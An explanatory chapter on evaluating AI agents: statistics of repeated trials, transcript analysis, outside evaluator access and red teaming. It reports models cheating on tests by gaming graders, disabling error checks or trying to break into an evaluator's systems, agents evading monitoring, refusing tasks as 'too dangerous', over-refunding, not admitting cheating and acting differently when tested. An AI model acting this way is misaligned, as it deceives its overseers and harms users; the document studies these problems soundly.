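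An evaluator who has run *m* trials of an item and seen *c* successes can estimate pass@k and pass^k by counting the possible groups of *k* trials. Suppose the assistant answers a question correctly in seven of ten trials. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. Only one of these groups is all failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. In 35 groups, all three answers are correct, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. Cubing the success rate instead gives 34%, and this method tends to overestimate pass^3 when there are few trials.

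In Bjarnason and colleagues' agent runs, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the bugs on a first attempt in one scaffold. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. If every bug had a 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, the agent would have solved 88% at least once and fewer than 1% every time. Its failures therefore depended partly on the task and partly on chance, like the refund assistant's.

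Researchers at Princeton University told NIST, in their comment on its benchmark guidance, that the two kinds of failure need different remedies. The shop's team can read the 24 questions that the assistant always gets wrong, and may find that they all concern gift cards and that the policy search never returns the gift card page. The 72 uncertain questions fail for different customers each day, and the team can't predict which customers from a similar list of faults.

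### Measuring an agent's reliability

The same Princeton group has built a set of 12 metrics around this idea. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, sort them into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | An example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Agreement in outcomes, actions and costs across five runs | The same claim gets the same decision |
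| Robustness | Accuracy with tool failures, changed data formats or reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy | It copes when the order database times out |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | It is less confident about answers that are wrong |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how badly | It never refunds the wrong amount |

Consistency of outcomes is the metric closest to the variance calculation. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the metric is the average score over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one with an even split scores 0. The score also equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). The refund assistant's average *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, so its true consistency is 1 − 4 × 0.09 = 0.64. If every question had a 70% chance of success, it would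 be 0.16.

An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so the consistency metric is informative only alongside accuracy. With only five runs, the formula also overstates the consistency of an inconsistent agent. An agent that passed or failed each run by coin toss would score about 0.2 on average, because five tosses never split evenly, so comparisons are fair only between agents with the same number of runs.

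Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from tau-bench. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. As in the group's comment to NIST, reliability lagged behind accuracy. The overall reliability score, the average of the first three dimensions, rose a little on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the request was reworded.

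Newer models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation on tau-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, which is also the error that would worry a refund team most.

There is less evidence for customer service than for general tasks. The researchers had to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench because of errors that earlier work had found, so each of the remaining 26 accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and other scaffolds might give different results.

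They leave safety out of the overall score on purpose, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and deletes a database the other 1% would still have a high average. Repeated runs can easily miss such failures. If the assistant refunds a customer twice in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, a team that runs 1,000 trials has a 37% chance of never seeing it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that when a system acts on the outside world or keeps a memory, evaluators should also check whether it can recover from errors and whether people can keep control of it.

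### Reporting the spread

A figure such as "70% ± 2" is ambiguous because researchers report different measures of spread. Bjarnason and colleagues put the standard deviation between runs after the ±. Rabanser and colleagues draw error bars of one standard error, while NIST draws 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide. A reader who mixes these up may misjudge whether two systems differ.

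The range from the best run to the worst is easy to understand, but unlike the standard deviation, it grows with the number of runs. In the table of factors in ISO 5725-6, the range that 95% of samples stay within rises from 2.8 standard deviations for two runs to 4.5 for ten. A team that did ten runs would therefore appear to have a less stable system than a team that did two.

With few runs, it's better to calculate the standard deviation from how much the trials disagree on each question than from the run totals. Five totals give an estimate that is typically off by about a third, whereas 200 questions with five trials each give a much steadier one. The team should still compare the two estimates, because the question-level one assumes that trials are independent. If the totals vary far more than it predicts, something probably affected whole runs, such as a change at the provider.

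After five runs, the shop could report its result like this:

> The assistant answered correctly in 70.0% of trials (200 questions, five trials each, temperature 1.0). The standard deviation of a single run's accuracy was 2.1 points. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 68.1–71.9% on these 200 questions and 64.9–75.1% on refund questions of this kind. The assistant answered 53% of the questions correctly in all five trials.

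Publishing the mark for every trial along with this takes one small file, and lets readers calculate any measure that the team left out.

### Dividing a budget between items and trials

If new questions cost nothing, the best plan for estimating general performance is to ask each question once and keep adding questions. A new question reduces both parts of the variance, but another trial of an old question reduces only one. In practice somebody has to write each question, work out the right answer and check it, while a trial may cost a few pence. Zhou and colleagues therefore give the best number of trials per question as

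*R* = √( (variance within items / variance between items) × (cost of a question / cost of a trial) )

Suppose a refund question costs £4 to write and check, and a trial costs £0.10 including the grading. The shop's ratio of variances is 0.75 and its ratio of costs is 40, so *R* is √30, or about 5.5. A budget of £900 would buy any of these combinations:

| Trials per question | Questions | Standard error for refund questions in general |
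|---|---|---|
| 1 | 219 | 3.1 points |
| 2 | 214 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 150 | 2.9 points |

The differences are small, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. Zhou and colleagues found the same on their programming problems, and concluded that the main reason to repeat there was to estimate the two variances.

A team can divide its budget as follows:

1. Run a pilot with two or three trials of at least half the questions, and calculate the variance within and between items.
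2. For a claim about these questions only, such as whether a new version does better on the same test, spend the money on trials. The number per question is the variance within items divided by the number of questions and by the square of the standard deviation the team can accept. To get down to one point, the shop needs 0.09 / (200 × 0.01²) = 4.5, or five trials.
3. For a claim about questions in general, use the formula for *R*, round it to a whole number of at least two, and spend the rest on new questions. Cover missing types of question before adding more of the same.
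4. For a claim that the system succeeds every time in *k* attempts, run at least *k* trials of every question, whatever the formula gives.

If a language model grader favours one system, adding more questions or trials does not help. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good*, only adding other graders reduces this bias.

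## Recording a run and giving outsiders access to the record

The mark for every trial shows which questions the refund assistant got wrong, but not what went wrong or whether it handled the passed trials properly. Suppose the shop lets the assistant issue refunds and tests it in a sandbox on 200 invented claims. It handles 140 correctly, so the score is again 70%. The transcript of one success shows that the assistant refunded £600 to a customer who was owed £60 for a jacket, noticed the mistake, cancelled the payment and refunded £60. The trial passed because the grader checked only the final state of the database. In one of the failures, the order lookup returned "permission denied" five times and the assistant gave up.

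The shop should worry more about the success than the failure, because an engineer can fix the permission in a minute, but the live payment system may not let anyone cancel a £600 refund. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists similar cases in which real agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

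### What to keep

Kirgis and colleagues divide the log of an agent's run into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (its reasoning, its actions and what came back) and outputs (the final answer and the grading). For the refund assistant, a usable record would contain the following, along with the settings in the run record:

| Part of the record | What it contains | What someone can check with it |
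|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The instructions, the customer's messages and the documents given to the model | Whether the assistant had the information it needed |
| Answers and reasoning | The full text, with a note if the provider summarised or withheld the reasoning | What the assistant told the customer |
| Tool actions | Each call to the order system and the reply | Whether the right person got the right amount, and on which attempt |
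| Errors | Timeouts, failed calls and retries | Whether a failure came from the assistant or the set-up |
| Grader outputs | What the grader received, the rubric, the mark and any explanation | Whether the mark was fair |
| Metadata | Times, token counts and error codes | Whether something changed partway through |
| Status of the run | Exploratory, tuning, final or discarded, with the reason for discarding it | Whether the team reported only the run it liked best |

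The inputs can be hard to reconstruct afterwards, because the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider may each add text. The simplest solution is to save the complete request that the scaffold sends. The grader's input is also worth saving, because a grader that received only the assistant's last message may have failed an assistant that mentioned the exception for sale items one message earlier.

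Teams often have good reasons to discard a run. Suppose the shop's first final run scores 61%, and the team finds that the policy search was offline for part of it. The team reruns everything and gets 70%. If the discarded run is on file, the buyer's engineer can check this explanation. The assistant got three of the 30 trials during the outage right. At a 70% rate, it would have gotten 21. The 18 missing correct answers account for the whole nine-point difference. Without the file, she couldn't tell whether the team reran the test because of the outage or kept rerunning it until it got a score it liked.

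The team should label a run as exploratory, tuning or final before it starts. If evaluators refine their procedure over several attempts, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants them to document what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results.

Complete records also matter when an evaluation goes badly wrong. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Its staff then reviewed every run, using automated scanning and expert reading, to establish what had happened and whether other runs contained anything similar. They needed the records of apparently normal runs to check for similar incidents.

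### Analysing transcripts step by step

Few teams can read everything they record. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, many equivalent to dozens of pages. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, explains how to combine human reading with software and follows one case from start to finish.

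The researchers ran agents ten times on each of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, where the agent has to find a hidden string of characters called a flag. The scores were lower than they expected, so they wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked as intended.

The sample consisted of transcripts from several models, with empty and incomplete runs removed. Evaluators should count the runs they remove, because the problem they are looking for may be what left a run incomplete. Dubois and colleagues advise drawing some transcripts at random and choosing others deliberately. Good choices include successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly hit a limit, and failures on easy tasks by a model that solved harder ones.

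Human readers found that in several low-scoring transcripts, the agent had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. This narrowed the question to how often agents refused.

A scanner is software that searches transcripts for a pattern. The first version looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and it missed refusals that used other words. The researchers replaced it with a language model that read the whole transcript and sorted it into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal. The new scanner at first sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so the researchers clarified its instructions. They recommend that a scanner cite the messages it relies on, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript.

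To check the scanner, a person labels a set of transcripts, and the team compares the scanner's labels with the person's. Suppose 20 of the shop's 1,000 transcripts contain a refund that breaks the policy. The scanner flags 30 transcripts, and 16 of them are real cases. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 16/30, or 53%. Its recall, the share of real cases that it finds, is 16/20, or 80%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.64 here.

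The refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998, and its four-way labels were right 99% of the time. These figures are probably slightly too high, since one of the researchers wrote the human labels. The check also led the team to redefine indirect refusal to include agents that gave up and called the puzzle unsolvable, and they then ran the revised scanner on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues prefer a final check on transcripts that nobody used to refine the rubric.

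A scanner that scores well in such a check can still produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose it catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other transcripts. If half of the validation transcripts are real cases, 99% of its flags there will be correct. If only one transcript in 1,000 is a real case in use, about nine out of ten flags will be wrong. That is tolerable when people review every flag, but it would greatly inflate an automatic count.

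The purpose of the analysis therefore determines which errors matter. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators looking for rare disasters, such as deleted databases, to focus on catching every one, because people can easily weed out false alarms. Evaluators who want to know whether some behaviour makes success more likely have to keep both misses and false alarms low.

### What transcripts revealed about a customer service benchmark

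Kirgis and colleagues applied their method to transcripts from 13 models on the airline tasks in tau-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, looks up bookings and follows a written policy. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They then gave two language models the transcripts and the answer key, asked them whether each failure was the agent's fault, and checked every task by hand.

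Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five trials (pass^5) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The arithmetic implies that agents averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed half, as expected if those tasks were nearly impossible to pass. But because the search started from tasks that agents failed, the researchers may also have removed some that were merely hard. A separate review by Amazon researchers is somewhat reassuring, since 20 of the 24 tasks they flagged were among the 25.

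The language models were much less accurate here than the refusal scanner:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon researchers | 24 | 83% | 80% |

The figures depend on the hand-checked list being correct. Deciding whether an answer key is consistent with a policy is harder than noticing a refusal, so a good validation result on one question is weak evidence of accuracy on another. Both models flagged nearly all the flawed tasks but also many sound ones, so they are useful for drawing up a shortlist but not for making the final decision.

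The transcripts also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The ratio is rough because there are so few tasks, but the difference matters to a shop choosing between the two, because real customers will soon learn which assistant yields to pressure.

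Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks would not replace reading run records, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The records also matter to evaluators who care only about real-world outcomes. An evaluation is supposed to predict future behaviour, and an agent that succeeded by luck or by a dangerous route may fail when something small changes.

Cost is a more serious objection. Scanners make mistakes, and running them on million-token transcripts is expensive, so the money might be better spent on more trials. Kirgis and colleagues think that close reading of a few transcripts usually provides more information than extra runs. They are clearly right about faults that affect every run, such as a wrong answer key.

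### Scores obtained without solving the task

Models sometimes pass a test without doing what it is meant to measure, by exploiting a gap between the intended task and the way the test implements it. NIST calls this evaluation cheating. CAISI searched its old transcripts and found two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets hold of the answer, for example from a published walkthrough or a later version of the software it is supposed to repair. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic check without solving the problem, for example by switching off the part of a program that reports errors.

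In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several language models reviewed each transcript together with the original score and the intended solution. Each model produced a confidence score from 1 to 10 that cheating had occurred, and CAISI counted a detection when the scores averaged at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. The tool may have missed other cases, so the figures are lower bounds.

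On Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by cheating in about 0.3% of the transcripts, which hardly affects an overall score. On an internal set of tasks about exploiting known software vulnerabilities, the figure was 4.8%, so marking those trials as failures would lower the average score by nearly five percentage points. The effect on comparisons between models could be larger, because the loopholes were concentrated in a few tasks and only some models used them. On most of the benchmarks, attempts to cheat failed much more often than they succeeded.

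The problem has since grown. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this behaviour tried to cheat in some of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. One evaluation was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no case where undetected cheating inflated those results.

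CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to close loopholes and state the rules clearly in the prompt. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. Evaluators can discard the affected trials if violations are rare, or have the scoring system mark them as failures if violations are common.

This choice can change a result beyond recognition. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. The same set of runs gave three estimates:

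| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting an attempt that used a loophole as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. A reader who saw only that figure could have placed the model far too low.

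### What a complete record can miss

Some providers hide a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, or return only a summary. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. METR received the unedited reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two evaluators using the same scanner may therefore be searching different records, and the one with summaries may report fewer problems because the summaries omit some.

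Even the full chain of thought may not contain the reason for an action. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about an action that counted as cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets the length of its own reasoning, rarely wrote any for that step. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Asking models afterwards was no more reliable, since they did not consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules.

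Suppose the refund assistant refuses a late return, the customer complains three times, and the assistant then grants the refund, writing that the item qualifies under the policy. To find out whether the complaints caused the refund, the team can rerun the claim several times with and without them. If the refunds occur only after complaints, the stated reason is wrong or at least incomplete. Comparisons like this provide better evidence about causes than reading the transcript does.

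Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, jointly found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

A test's set-up can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues describe a benchmark of harmful requests in which error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. In 2025, Scale AI's *I'm Afraid I Can't Let You Do That* described a test in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional engineer. The model recognised the first version as a test without any hint, and did so again after the testers changed the names. After they added ordinary work emails and made the incriminating ones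 subtler, the model's reasoning no longer mentioned a test. The model may have been fooled, or it may have stopped writing down its suspicion. The testers could not see the reasoning of two other models, so they could not report whether those models were aware of the test.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not quantify either. Its staff were somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. They would be more worried by a later model that seemed much better behaved, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

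A scanner can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but it misses suspicions the model never writes down. Dubois and colleagues provide a scanner that returns yes, no or unsure and records whether the suspicion appears only in the model's private reasoning. It is better to compare behaviour directly. The shop could write 200 attempted frauds in two versions, one realistic and the other with an obvious sign of a test, such as a customer named "Test User 7". If the assistant resists 95% of the obvious tests and 80% of the realistic ones, the sign raises its resistance rate by 15 percentage points. The rate with real customers could be lower than 80%, because the assistant may have recognised some of the realistic versions as tests too.

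### Four levels of outside access

Outsiders can check only as much as the people who hold the record let them see.

| Level of access | What outsiders can check | What they still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | Whether it fits with other published results | Almost everything about how it came about |
| Published transcripts | Grading errors, cheating, differences in set-up | Runs that the evaluator left out; behaviour on new tasks |
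| Query access | Behaviour on their own tasks | Training, internal use, the developer's own tests |
| Evaluators inside the company | Training data, monitoring systems, incidents, staff knowledge | Whatever the agreement excludes |

Published transcripts have already helped people find problems that scores did not show. The maintainers of SWE-bench host transcripts of the runs listed on its public leaderboard. When users found that agents could look up future fixes in a project's history, others could use the transcripts to assess the effect on old results. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own staff allowed it. The benchmark's documentation had not specified whether agents should have access.

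With query access, evaluators send their own tasks to the model. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report before publication. Both sides informally understood that this review was only about confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

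Evaluators working inside a company can find problems that queries alone would not reveal. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to study the system that monitors its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it removed.

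#### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes their access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

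METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's prior approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

Only METR has these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission.

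#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. METR studies alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Apollo Research assesses whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

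Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI chooses which employees they can speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it because a finding is unfavourable.

The blogger thezvi quotes the rules for Apollo's publications in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI's own announcement, *Our first phase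 of embedded assessments* (2026), adds that OpenAI can request publication delays.

The rule about conversations could keep important findings from readers. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that the monitoring system had been off for a weekend. Apollo could look for that weekend's logs, but if OpenAI withheld them for security reasons and declined to confirm the engineer's account, readers would learn only that Apollo had been unable to publish something.

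#### Is this enough?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' scope is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to further employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

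The critics are right that these terms don't deliver what was promised. Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer because its evaluators can follow leads the company didn't anticipate. A narrow assessment can still be valuable if the report states its limits, because readers can then accept the findings about training without assuming anything about internal use.

Better access does not give evaluators more time. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a company like Anthropic and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. An earlier investigation supports him. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated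 much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Evaluators with employee-level access face the same problem as a team with 6,390 transcripts, and their conclusions depend on how well they have checked their scanners.

### Reasons for withholding the record

Privacy is the easiest reason to accept. The shop's sandbox contains a copy of its order database, so the transcripts may include real customers' addresses. The usual remedy is to replace names and addresses, as Kirgis and colleagues suggest, and give independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. Replacing names is not always enough, since an unusual order on a particular date can identify a customer.

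Security is a stronger reason to withhold a transcript that contains a working cyberattack or advice on weapons. Anthropic also argues that some details of its safety work would help malicious people. These risks justify keeping such transcripts from the public, but not from a qualified evaluator, who can report how many attacks worked without publishing them.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as how they train their models and how much computing power they use. According to The Straits Times, they fear that evaluators will take such information to rivals. OpenAI responded in its summer pilot by issuing its own devices, which never left the building. Companies may also redact something embarrassing and call it a secret. An evaluator who has seen the full text can guard against this, though the credibility of its assurance depends on how free it was to report otherwise. METR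 checked the redactions in its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report and judged them justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside four companies, states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

Finally, published transcripts reveal the test questions to suppliers, and the questions may also end up in models' training data. CAISI's compromise is to publish transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and withhold the rest. If even that is impossible, evaluators can still publish their settings and explain how they searched the transcripts for cheating.

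The shop could publish every mark and 20 full transcripts, and let the buyer's engineer read the other 180 at its office. The engineer should pick the 20 at random, because the shop would be tempted to choose flattering ones. The shop would then have to replace the 20 published questions before the next test.

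## Repeating evaluations that rest on human or model judgement

The buyer's engineer can rerun the 200 questions, but she can't repeat the shop's field test under the same conditions. The original customers now know how the refund policy works, and some have made up their minds about the assistant, so she would have to test either experienced users or different people.

She can still copy the procedure by giving her customers the same instructions and survey questions and scoring the outcomes by the same rules. She can also copy the recruitment rule if it is precise, such as "every customer who opens the chat about a refund between 6 p.m. and midnight, once each". Under a loose rule such as "customers who agreed to help", she could recruit students where the shop had recruited pensioners, and she would then learn little about the assistant from a different result.

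It is easier to repeat an evaluation in which people mark the assistant's answers than one in which people use the assistant. Staff who mark answers are part of the measuring system, and the answers don't change. The team can shuffle the answers and have the same staff mark them again a month later, when they have forgotten most of their earlier marks. A field test is harder to repeat with the same customers because they are part of what the team is measuring, and they retain what they learned during the first test.

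In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how people report AI evaluations. Citing Belz and colleagues (2023), among others, they conclude that repeating a human evaluation requires clear criteria, the instructions to the evaluators and the details of the procedure. For the refund assistant, the developer would need to record whether a polite but incomplete answer counts as helpful, whether evaluators may open the policy page, and whether they mark 20 answers in a sitting or all 200. Dhar and colleagues' sample reporting cards have no separate field for any of this, so a developer could fill one in and still leave it out.

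### How closely two human evaluations agree

Belz and colleagues compare an original human evaluation with its repeat by calculating the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. With few results, researchers usually add a small correction:

coefficient of variation = (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × 100 × standard deviation / mean

Here *n* is the number of results. Suppose the shop's markers give the assistant an average of 3.2 for politeness on a scale from 0 to 4, and the engineer's markers give the same answers an average of 2.8. The mean is 3.0, the standard deviation is 0.4/√2 = 0.28, and the coefficient is 10.6%. If the two results were identical, the coefficient would be 0%.

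Because the coefficient divides by the mean, it depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same judgements would average 4.2 and 3.8, and the coefficient would fall to 8.0%. It also depends on which end of the scale is good. If both teams had asked about rudeness, the same opinions would give averages of 0.8 and 1.2 and a coefficient of 32%. Coefficients from different studies are therefore comparable only if their scales start at zero and run in the same direction.

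The conclusion can also reverse even when the coefficient is low. Suppose both sets of markers give a rival assistant 3.0. The shop's markers give the refund assistant 3.2 and so prefer it, while the engineer's markers prefer the rival. That reversal matters more than the 10.6% to a manager choosing between the two assistants, so a repeat should also report whether the ranking changed.

### Red teams

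Red-team results vary more, because the people looking for weaknesses decide what to try. A former fraud investigator might attack the refund assistant with forged receipts, while a linguist might switch languages mid-sentence. The developer's guesses about likely harms influence who is on the team and which scenarios it tests, so a harm that nobody predicted may go untested. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported on a workshop whose participants agreed that red teaming had no established best practices. CSET describes an exercise's result as a snapshot under specific conditions.

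Red-team results depend on when the exercise takes place and how long it lasts. The model, its guardrails and the known tricks all change between exercises, and a longer exercise finds more flaws. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a team that makes 30 attempts has a 45% chance of at least one success, and a team that makes 200 has a 98% chance. A report that the red team broke the assistant is therefore almost meaningless without the number of attempts.

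Incentives also affect what testers find. A tester who earns £50 for every successful attack has a reason to find one easy trick and submit 20 variations of it, while a tester paid by the hour can spend a day on an idea that may fail. The supplier's own employees may stop early if a serious finding would delay the launch.

A repeatable protocol can hold most of these conditions constant, but not the ideas that occur to testers. It would specify the forbidden outcomes and the testers' skills, hours, access and pay. It would also define success, for example as an attack that works in at least three of five attempts, and require testers to log their failures.

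CSET suggests always testing an unguarded version of the model as well, which could make results from different teams easier to compare. Suppose a strong team breaks the unguarded assistant in 30 of 40 scenarios and the guarded assistant in 6, while a weaker team breaks them in 15 and 3. The teams' success rates against the guarded assistant differ by a factor of two, but both teams find that the guardrails stopped 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The two percentages won't always match, since a skilled team may be particularly good at getting round guardrails.

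CSET also suggests measuring the edit distance between successful prompts, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into another. If last month's attack works on the new version after three characters are changed, the developer has probably blocked a phrase without fixing the weakness. But edit distance doesn't measure differences in meaning, and adding the word "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning by changing only a few characters.

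Disagreement between red teams can help estimate how many weaknesses a system has. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and another, working independently, finds 10, four of which the first team also found. The first team found 40% of the second team's weaknesses. If it found the same share of all weaknesses, that suggests a total of about 12/0.4 = 30, of which the two teams together have found 18. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate of 30 is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses, which makes their overlap too large.

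### Uplift studies and NIST's draft

Uplift studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft on best practices for these studies (SP 2400-801) and invited comments until 22 February. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses "SI" in its title because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI, the centre behind the draft, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

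Demand for these studies has grown because benchmarks don't show whether a model provides uplift. METR (2026) gives an example from early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether such a model would let a novice do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, so researchers ran a randomised trial that summer.

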